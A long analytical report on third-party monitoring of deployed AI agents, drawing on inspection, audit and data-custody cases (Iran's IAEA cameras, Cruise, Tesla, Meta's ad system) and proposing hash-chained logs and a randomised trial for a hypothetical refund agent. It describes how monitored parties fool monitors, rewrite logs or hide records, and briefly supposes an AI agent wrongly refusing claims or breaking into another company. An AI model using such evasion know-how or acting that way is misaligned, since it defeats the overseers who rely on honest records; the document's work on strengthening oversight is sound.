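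New cameras could not repair the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that recordings show a workshop had made 1,000 centrifuge rotors by June 2022, and Iran later declares that it made 400 more while the cameras were gone. Inspectors count 1,400, which matches the declaration. The count would also match if the workshop had made 600 more and sent 200 to an undeclared site. A short gap does less damage, presumably because a workshop can make only a limited number of rotors in three weeks. Crisis Group quotes Grossi as telling reporters in 2022 that nobody could enter an agreement "without knowing what your baseline is".

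The IAEA kept track of Iran's uranium for longer, because inspectors kept measuring it under a separate, compulsory safeguards agreement. That ended in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. At that point the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, but that by June 2026 the agency could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

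The agency's latest report, of 13 November 2026, has not changed that. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's statement that the agency cannot rule out diversion of declared material, which is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. Inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the loss of continuity "has a cause", namely the attacks, as Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports. He has a point about the uranium, though Iran itself removed the cameras in 2022.

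In its 2025 report, the IAEA described the loss of knowledge about uranium as urgent, but said only the earlier losses were impossible to restore. The agency knows roughly how much uranium existed in June 2025. If Iran let inspectors weigh and test what remains, they could compare the result with that figure, allowing for losses in the attacks. They have no such starting total for centrifuges made while production was unmonitored.

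A monitor can examine a saved copy of an AI model months later. But if a company turned off its agents' logs for three weeks in March, an inspection in April would not recover what the agents did, except where they left traces on somebody else's systems.

### China's automated air-quality stations

Local officials in China once had custody of the pollution readings that their superiors used to judge them. Cities reported their own counts of "blue sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below a set limit. Slides published by ABFER, an Asian network of finance and economics researchers, cite a 2014 paper by Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang that found signs of manipulation in the way readings clustered around that limit. From 2013 to 2015, China built a national network of about 1,500 automated stations that reported in real time from 367 cities.

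Automated monitoring began on different days in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses these dates to make 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation. Real pollution depends on weather, traffic and industry, which would not be expected to change on the day a station switched over. Yet reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If all of that rise came from earlier under-reporting, a city with a true level of 135 had been reporting 100.

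Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Officials' incentives explain this pattern more easily than a difference between instruments does, although new instruments can read higher than old ones even if nobody has cheated. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, so the earlier figures had probably led some people to protect themselves too little.

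Automation protected readings from tampering only after the instruments had made them. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the air inlets of automated stations. The stations then sent accurate measurements of filtered air, and a court later jailed the officials. The ABFER slides also discuss a newer study of pollution control in China, which found that monitors had formed collusive ties through procurement and that under-reporting followed. Taking the data away from one group does not help much if another group with similar incentives controls the equipment.

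### Two hours of cockpit sound

A cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation, radio calls and warning sounds in a case built to survive a crash. It records in a loop, so new sound replaces the oldest. Since 2012, US airliners have had to keep at least the last two hours. Before that, many kept only 30 minutes.

This works well for a crash that cuts the power, because the recording stops at the right moment, but after a safe landing the recorder can keep running and erase the evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed about 20 minutes after take-off, but nobody cut the recorder's power in time, and it recorded over the whole emergency. A year earlier, an American Airlines jet had crossed a runway in New York in front of a departing Delta aircraft, then flown on to London. The recordings from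 both aircraft were overwritten. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, counted at least ten of the board's investigations since 2018 in which a recording had been overwritten.

In 2024 Congress required 25-hour recorders on newly built airliners from 2025 and on existing ones by 2030. After a seven-hour flight, an airline would have about 18 hours to save the recording before the recorder overwrote it. That would not help with a fault discovered a week later. AI monitors will often have the same problem, since a customer may not discover a wrong decision until a bill or letter arrives. How long a log should be kept therefore depends on how long people take to notice the harm, which the retailer could estimate from the dates of past complaints.

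Pilots have long worried that employers or the public might listen to their private conversations on cockpit voice recordings. US rules bar the Federal Aviation Administration from using the recordings to penalise pilots, and the accident investigator publishes transcripts of the relevant parts instead of the audio. These limits made it easier to ask pilots to accept longer recordings.

### Cruise's account of a collision

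The maker of an AI system may hold the only conclusive record of what the system did. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise had video of all this. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. Staff planned to play the video without describing what it showed. In several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The department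 suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

The written crash reports that Cruise had to file with NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and paid a $500,000 fine.

This could happen without anyone altering the video because the regulators relied on Cruise to choose what to show them and to describe it. They would have been better placed if the taxi had sent the complete recording to an outside custodian straight after the collision, before anyone at Cruise decided how to present it.

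### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and other data, then deleted its own copy. Tesla had the only accessible version. In the lawsuit that followed, Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who examined a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the deleted file, including evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found the file on its servers. Its lawyer told The Washington Post that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything on purpose.

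Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot was on the accelerator. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car's software had detected the obstacles ahead. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict. The verdict doesn't explain why the file was missing for so long, and a large company can lose track of one file among millions. The plaintiffs could show that the file existed only because the car's computer had survived and its memory still held traces of it. The customer of a refund agent that runs on a remote server has no such computer to examine.

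If the car had given the owner or the police a receipt with the file's name and time, they could have asked for the file by name in 2019. AI systems can easily produce such receipts.

### Chaining log entries together

The receipt relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file or text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text that gives the same code. Real codes often have 64 characters, but this invented example uses four.

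Suppose the refund agent handles a claim for a torn coat and logs three entries. The software computes a code for each entry from the entry's text and the previous code.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02. Customer reports a torn coat, $60, and sends a photograph | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03. Agent refuses: no damage visible | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 14:05. Customer objects; agent repeats the refusal | b904 | 2fa8 |

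The next day a manager sees that the photograph clearly shows a tear. To hide the mistake, he changes the second entry to "Agent refuses: returned too late". Three measures make such a change progressively harder to conceal.

1. **Chaining the entries.** The altered second entry gives a new code, say 51d3, which doesn't match the stored b904. If the manager replaces that code too, the third entry no longer fits, because the software computed its code from b904. A careless edit therefore shows up. But a manager who controls the whole log can recompute the third code as well, say to c66a, and the chain will look perfect again. This takes a computer a fraction of a second.
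2. **Lodging the last code with an outsider.** At 14:06 the software sends 2fa8 to the independent monitor. When the monitor later recomputes the chain from the altered log, it gets c66a and knows that someone has changed something. The code reveals nothing readable about the customer, and a year of hourly codes would take up about half a megabyte.
3. **Giving a third party a second copy.** The lodged code shows that the log has changed, but not what it said before. It is also no help in rebuilding a log that the retailer has deleted. A full copy solves both problems, because the monitor can check the copy against 2fa8 and read the original reason for the refusal. The retailer could encrypt the copy and give the key to someone else, so that the custodian cannot read customers' messages.

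If the software lodged a code only at midnight, the manager could rewrite the day's entries until then. The retailer could also keep two versions of the log and lodge a code for one with the monitor and a code for the other with a regulator, so the monitor and the regulator need to compare the codes they receive.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the company that fingerprinted public web addresses checked some pages more than once. Of 298 pages whose code had changed, 294 were exactly as long as before, so a monitor that compared only page lengths instead of fingerprints would have missed nearly all the changes.

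### What the chain cannot prove

The software might log "no photograph sent" because the customer's photograph failed to upload, or because the retailer programmed it to write that whenever the retailer wanted to refuse a claim. In both cases, the false entry gets a valid code, later entries build on it, the monitor receives the correct last code, and the custodian stores an exact copy. All three measures preserve the false entry, and someone would need the customer's phone or another outside record to discover that it is false.

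The chain can't show that the log is complete either. If the retailer numbers its sessions in order and chains them together, the later removal of session 48,213 would be detectable. But a session that was never logged has no number or code, so finding it would again take an outside record, such as the payment company's.

Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence by who could have altered it. Signed entries with codes stored outside the company rank above an ordinary company log, but the company could still invent an entry before it submits the code. To prevent that, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose producing the record inside protected hardware that lets an outsider verify which program is running, so the company could not secretly replace the logging program with one that writes false reasons. Outsiders would still have to trust the hardware's maker, and the correct program would still record a false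 statement if a customer typed one.

They also want every important record to state whether the observation was complete, which group of cases it came from, and what the record's makers left out and why. For the refund agent, this declaration might read, "All sessions in March except 1,200 lost in a crash on the 9th." A company could lie in the declaration, but a monitor could test that specific claim, and a false claim is harder to explain away than an undeclared gap.

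A retailer could adopt chaining and hourly lodging at almost no cost, and an AI company has little reason to refuse them, since the codes reveal no secrets. Full outside copies are worth their cost and risk mainly where the party that would be blamed holds the decisive record, as Cruise and Tesla did.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

Keeping records longer protects evidence but also retains people's private conversations. This conflict reached a US court in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, but some of that evidence was disappearing because OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them.

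On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most use of OpenAI's models through other companies' software. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to keep nothing. One concern was that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving conversations would have made the practice look rarer than it was.

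OpenAI argued that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to hundreds of millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. A district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI stored the data separately and said that only a small legal and security team could access them. In October the court ended the duty to save newly deleted data, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified.

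Deleted chats could not be recovered, and the order solved that problem for the newspaper by saving everyone's chats, including medical questions and family quarrels with no bearing on copyright. Stored records can be stolen, misused by staff or demanded by other courts. In a separate ruling, the court made OpenAI give the news organisations 20 million older ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. These came from its ordinary logs, not from the deleted chats, so a company may have to hand over users' conversations even without a preservation order.

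A monitoring programme could avoid most of this by keeping different records for different periods. The retailer might delete most refund sessions after 60 days but keep a random 1% for a year. At a million sessions a month, it would hold about 2.1 million sessions at any time instead of 12 million. The sample would be enough to estimate how often common faults occurred last spring. It would almost certainly not contain the session of a particular customer who complained after five months. The retailer should therefore also tell customers how long they have to complain, and freeze the record as soon as anyone does.

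If the software chains hash codes of the entries instead of their text, the retailer can erase a customer's words without breaking the chain. A customer who saved her own copy of the session could later prove that it matched the codes. The software needs to add a random secret to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short message such as "refund refused" and test the guess against its code. The customer needs the secrets for her own entries to prove the match. The log should also record who asked for each deletion. Otherwise, a monitor who finds 300 erased sessions can't tell whether customers requested the deletions for privacy or a manager requested them to hide a fault.

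## Whether monitoring programmes improve conduct

Secure records let a monitor count violations, but the count alone doesn't show whether monitoring made anyone behave better. A programme can help the monitor find more violations, persuade the monitored party to report more of its own, lead that party to commit fewer, or reduce harm to other people. These effects can move in different directions, so an evaluation has to measure them separately.

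Suppose the retailer's refund agent wrongly refuses 1,000 honest claims a month, and the retailer's own checks find 10% of them. A year after an independent monitor starts work, the number of wrongful refusals on record has risen from 100 to 200 a month. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| | Wrongful refusals | Share found | Number on record | Customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
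| Before the monitor | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $60,000 |
| After: better conduct, better detection | 500 | 40% | 200 | $30,000 |
| After: worse conduct, same detection | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | $120,000 |
| After: fewer but costlier mistakes | 500 | 40% | 200 | $75,000 |

In the last row, the agent no longer refuses claims for cheap items but still refuses claims for expensive ones, so the average mistake costs a customer $150 instead of $60.

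To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs a comparison group and a measure of wrongful refusals that doesn't depend on how hard the monitor looks, such as test claims from ordinary accounts. If wrongful refusals fall in a year from 1,000 to 700 at monitored retailers and from 1,000 to 750 at similar retailers without a monitor, monitoring probably prevented about 50 of them, and other changes, such as the developer improving the model, account for the remaining 250.

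Choosing the monitored retailers at random makes it likely that the two groups were similar at the start. If retailers volunteered, the most careful ones might sign up, and they might have improved without monitoring.

### Audits, inspections and bank supervision

Indonesian villages have used government money to build local roads, and officials could steal some of it by billing for more gravel or labour than they used. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in more than 600 villages. Some of them, chosen at random, learned before building began that auditors would certainly come. To measure the effect independently of the auditors, Olken had engineers dig into the finished roads and estimate what each had cost, then compared these estimates with what the villages said they had spent.

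About 28% of the money was missing in villages where an audit remained unlikely. Making an audit certain cut that share by about eight percentage points, enough for Olken to judge the audits cost-effective, but most of the theft continued. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, perhaps because auditors were less likely to object to that than to false receipts.

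The same experiment tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves, by inviting more of them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. Olken suggests that people left the monitoring to others. A labourer knows when he hasn't been paid and gains by complaining, whereas each villager loses very little when gravel goes missing. Users of AI systems may likewise complain when they don't receive $60 they are owed, while few would report a fault that costs each of them a few cents.

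Workplace inspections in California provide evidence about harm itself. The state's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (Levine, 2012, testimony to Congress). The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages or sales. They estimated average savings of about $355,000 per inspected workplace over five years, far more than one inspection is likely to cost.

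The team counted injuries from compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs. An inspector who finds gaps in a log will make the firm record more injuries, so inspections might have appeared to make workplaces more dangerous if the team had used the logs. Compensation claims could undercount injuries if inspected firms discouraged injured workers from claiming.

A later trial by the same three researchers supports the result. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes the trial, which studied federal inspections of the most hazardous workplaces, typically those with two to four times the average US injury rate. They found that an inspection prevented about 9% of serious injuries over the next five years. A replication by a different team would be stronger evidence.

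An office move in 1983 came close to removing bank supervisors at random, which no government would do deliberately. The agency that supervised savings and loan institutions, which mainly make home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 supervision staff chose to leave. The two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions.

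In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) compared these institutions with others under the same regulations elsewhere. With hardly any supervision, the affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and failed more often. The failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions. In 1986 the agency sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks, and Kandrac and Schlusche found that the additional risk-taking then stopped.

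The regional economy is unlikely to explain why risk rose as supervision fell. The affected region depended heavily on oil, whose price collapsed in 1986. Manela (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a set of comments on the study, points out that a bad economy could increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. But the supervisors left because of the office move, and Kandrac and Schlusche found none of the same patterns in otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor.

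The study measures an almost total loss of supervision, so an agency can't use it to decide whether to add a tenth more examiners to an adequate team. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* provides some evidence on smaller differences by comparing banks that received extra attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district with similar banks that did not. The more closely supervised banks' loans were less risky, and their growth and profits were no lower.

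### Cameras on boats and logging devices in lorries

Monitoring may change what people report more than what they do. In July 2015, Australia introduced cameras in several fisheries, including a tuna and billfish fishery and a gillnet fishery. Crews already had to record in a logbook everything they caught or threw back. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, compared logbooks from the first two years of camera monitoring with those from the previous six years.

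After the cameras arrived, crews generally reported throwing back more fish and encountering more protected animals. EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring* describes these changes as significant and concludes that the logbooks became more accurate. That is the most likely explanation, because crews had a new reason to expect that someone would catch an omission. A rise in reported turtle deaths would then give scientists more accurate data, even though it would look like a worsening record.

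However, the study had no comparison group of boats without cameras. More turtles may have entered the fishing grounds after 2015, or crews may have changed where they fished. The rise in Chinese pollution readings after automation is easier to interpret because it happened on the day each city switched over, while the Australian comparison spans eight years.

Emery, Noriega and colleagues, in *Measuring congruence between electronic monitoring and logbook data*, tested this more directly by checking logbooks against the video. Such a check can show how accurate the logbooks are now, but not how accurate they were before, since nobody filmed the earlier trips. Neither comparison shows whether crews killed fewer protected animals once the cameras were on board.

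For American lorry drivers, the evidence on conduct and harm points in opposite directions. Electronic logging devices, compulsory since December 2017, were meant to prevent crashes by stopping tired drivers from exceeding their legal hours. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the US Department of Transportation forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

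*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined the US mandate for electronic logging devices in lorries, using data that included four million roadside inspections. Drivers obeyed the limits on their hours much more often after the mandate, but crashes did not fall. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes rose by 11.6% among the smallest carriers and by 9% among those with two to 20 lorries. Police and inspectors also cited drivers more often for speeding and other unsafe driving, especially at small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before.

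Scott and colleagues explain this as displacement. Many drivers earn more if they cover more miles, and those who can no longer hide extra hours can make up the distance by driving faster. The devices recorded drivers' hours accurately, but a regulator who looked only at those records would have thought the roads had become safer.

The rise in crashes is less certain than the improvement in compliance with hours limits. The mandate took effect for all carriers at once, so the best comparison was with large carriers, many of which already had the devices. Small carriers differ from large ones in other ways, and strong demand for freight in 2018 may have encouraged them to hurry. Balthrop limited his claim to the short term, saying that the mandate "did not immediately achieve its goal of reducing accidents".

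The officially forecast reduction in crashes was also too small to detect easily. The police record roughly 400,000 crashes involving large lorries each year, so preventing 1,844 would reduce the total by less than 0.5%. The lack of a visible fall therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but the estimated increases at small carriers are far larger than the forecast reduction. The devices may still be worth their cost, since the department expected most of the financial benefit to come from less paperwork.

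### Meta's housing advertisements

The closest AI case to these programmes concerns Meta's system for deciding who sees advertisements. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of using algorithms that discriminated between Facebook users when delivering housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, the company paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). This software changes the bids that Meta's system makes for an advertiser, so that an advertisement reaches more of a group it has been missing.

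The settlement also required an outside reviewer to check the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department had to approve the choice. The court had the final say in disputes over what information Meta had to provide, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

For each advertisement, Meta compares two groups. One is the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's chosen criteria, with more weight for those who have recently seen more advertisements. The other is the audience that actually saw the advertisement, counted by views. The variance is half the sum of the differences between their shares. Suppose the eligible audience is 50% women and 50% men, but women account for 60% of the views and men for 40%:

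½ × (|50% − 60%| + |50% − 40%|) = 10%

To remove the difference, a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. Meta does the same calculation for race, which it estimates from users' surnames and postcodes.

The targets require a set share of housing advertisements to have a variance of no more than 10%, and a smaller share to have a variance of no more than 5%. These shares, which the settlement calls "coverage", are pass rates and do not measure how much activity a monitor observes. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same.

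Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023, 2024) cover May to August of each year. The table gives the pass rates for advertisements with more than 1,000 views.

| Test | Target, 2023 | Result, 2023 | Target, 2024 | Result, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 87.2% | 94.5% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 79.1% | 89.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
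| Race, variance up to 5% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly on every test in both reports. Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, so the match shows that Meta's arithmetic was correct but doesn't show whether the totals were accurate.

Guidehouse tested part of the process that produced the totals. It invented a million users and 1,000 advertisements, had Meta run this data through its software, and compared the output with its own calculations. Meta's sampling of users looked random, as it should. But the pass rate depended heavily on the minimum probability required before the software assigned someone a race. Meta set this at 50%. When Guidehouse raised it to 60%, the share of invented advertisements within the 5% limit rose from 36.6% to 48.5%, although random noise that Meta adds for privacy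 may explain some of the difference. Meta's setting gave the lower pass rate in this test, so it doesn't seem to have made the company's results look better. Still, the two settings gave results almost 12 percentage points apart, and Meta had passed the equivalent real test in 2023 by only about four points.

Independent researchers tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) without Meta's data. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought 36 pairs of matching advertisements for things like golf, hair products and university courses. They labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement, which switches the VRS on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the VRS brought it below 5%.

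The team couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so it estimated them by averaging the audiences that the VRS had produced. This weakens the test, because it makes those advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been. The large differences within the pairs are still good evidence that the software changed who saw the advertisements.

The VRS also had drawbacks that Guidehouse received no data on. Advertisements with the system on reached about 10% fewer people, and reaching each thousand people cost about 12% more. In four of the six tests of a hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less than they did without the VRS, so the system made delivery more equal partly by showing the advertisement to fewer people. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups instead, and found that this reached more people in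 every group at a lower cost than the VRS. The VRS's lower reach and higher cost therefore resulted from Meta's design.

The metric leaves two loopholes. Because it counts views instead of people, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives every advertisement the same weight. If Meta exempted only the largest 19% of advertisements, which the 81% target for race would allow, about 79% of views could escape the limit. Imana and colleagues calculated this from political advertisements and found no evidence that Meta had exempted the largest ones. Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that passed and failed, but its job was to verify the agreed metric.

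Meta has also voluntarily applied the VRS to advertisements for jobs and credit, without binding targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under all three labels. Black users made up 60% to 65% of its audience without the VRS, 43% to 44% under the housing label, and 55% to 60% under the job and credit labels. The voluntary version therefore changed the audience much less. The targets, the reviewer or the threat of a return to court may have led Meta to make a greater effort on housing. But the comparison used only one advertisement and three audiences, and it can't separate these influences.

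The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The page was last updated in January 2025, so it is unclear whether Meta kept meeting the targets after that or how the programme ended.

Courts still use this approach. In August 2026 a judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children (Hunton, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*, 2026). Meta and the states will jointly choose an auditor. Biometric Update's *Meta agrees to enhanced age assurance in $18B settlement* reports that the auditor will review limits on age-check error rates, including a false positive rate of no more than 3% for users aged 13 to 15.

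### What accompanied better conduct

The programmes differ in what follows a bad finding and in how easily the monitored party can satisfy the monitor without solving the problem.

| Programme | What could follow a bad finding | A way to satisfy the monitor without solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Village road audits | Exposure at a village meeting, possibly prosecution | Hire relatives instead of inflating bills |
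| California inspections | Orders and fines | Tidy up for the inspector's visit |
| Savings and loan supervision | Restrictions or closure | Hide bad loans |
| Lorry logging devices | Fines and orders to stop driving | Drive faster |
| Meta's VRS | A return to court | Show fewer people the advertisement |

The feature of these programmes with the best support is that findings could lead to consequences. In all five, someone with legal authority could act on the findings, and in the Gujarat experiment plants reduced pollution mainly where they were likely to face a penalty. Most AI evaluators have no such authority behind them. They can embarrass a company, which may be enough if its customers care, but none of these studies tested publicity alone.

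Surprise seems to matter less than one might expect. Officials in the Indonesian villages knew that auditors would come, and they still stole less. They couldn't thicken a road just for the day of the audit, but polluters near the American air monitors could cut emissions for a day, and hospital staff could clean their hands while an auditor watched. Unpredictable timing is therefore most useful where people can behave well temporarily.

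A measurable target makes failure hard to dispute, but it can lead people to neglect whatever it leaves out. The lorry rule measured hours but not speed, and Meta's metric measured balance but not the number of people reached. A monitor should therefore track at least one outcome that the company has no target for. If a refund agent has a target for wrongful refusals, for example, the monitor could count the fraudulent claims it pays, because a retailer could meet the target by approving every claim.

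The Gujarat reform is the main evidence for re-checks, though nobody knows how much re-checks would achieve alone. Guidehouse's work had no equivalent, because nobody regularly compared Meta's totals with an outside measurement. Imana and colleagues showed that such a comparison could be made for $20 per advertisement.

These conclusions come mostly from comparing programmes in different countries and industries, and no study varied all of these features separately. The Indonesian and Californian monitors were government officials, so they may have had more influence than a nonprofit that a company invites in, even if both found the same faults.

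### A trial with the refund agent

Nobody appears to have published a controlled evaluation of third-party monitoring of a deployed AI system. The paired advertisements were a controlled test of Meta's software, but they didn't compare a company with a reviewer to one without.

A trial with the refund agent is feasible. Suppose the developer sells it to several hundred retailers, and 180 agree to take part before they know which group they will join. The trial could work as follows:

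1. Researchers assign 60 retailers at random to each of three groups. The first has no outside monitor. In the second, a monitor reads 500 randomly chosen sessions a month and sends its findings only to the retailer. In the third, the same monitor does the same work but also sends its findings to a consumer agency, which can order repayments and fines.
2. After four months, testers who don't know which group a retailer belongs to send each one 100 honest claims through ordinary accounts.
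3. The testers also send each retailer 25 fraudulent claims and make 25 honest claims by telephone. These would reveal whether a retailer had started approving everything or had moved its wrongful refusals to a channel the monitor doesn't cover.
4. Monitoring stops after six months, and the testers return three months later to see whether any improvement has lasted.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of monitoring with private reports. Comparing the last two would show the added effect of a possible penalty, which is unclear from existing studies. Random assignment would also keep model updates from biasing these comparisons, as long as the developer releases each update to all three groups at the same time.

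The trial needs many retailers because each one's sessions follow the same instructions. If the agent wrongly refused 10% of honest test claims without a monitor and 7% with one, and the correlation within a retailer was 0.03, 60 retailers per group would give slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten per group would give only about a 23% chance, even with 100 claims per retailer. If staging a test claim cost $20, the first round would cost $540,000. Reading 500 sessions a month for each of 120 retailers, at two minutes a session, would take 12,000 hours over six months and cost $600,000 at $50 an hour. With the second round of tests, the trial would cost about $1.7 million.

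A monitor's findings can also help retailers that have no monitor. If a monitor discovers that the agent misreads dark photographs, the developer may correct the model for everybody. Wrongful refusals would then fall equally in all three groups, and monitoring would wrongly appear to have had no effect. The Ghana researchers faced the opposite problem, because observers there pushed registrations into neighbouring areas. The refund trial could use faults in each retailer's own instructions as its main measure and list separately the corrections that the developer made because of the monitor.

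The trial also couldn't measure whether monitoring prevents very rare disasters, such as an agent breaking into another company, because there would be too few to compare even if every AI company took part. Researchers could instead study an earlier step by giving all companies in a trial the same list of known weaknesses and measuring whether the companies with an outside monitor fixed them sooner.
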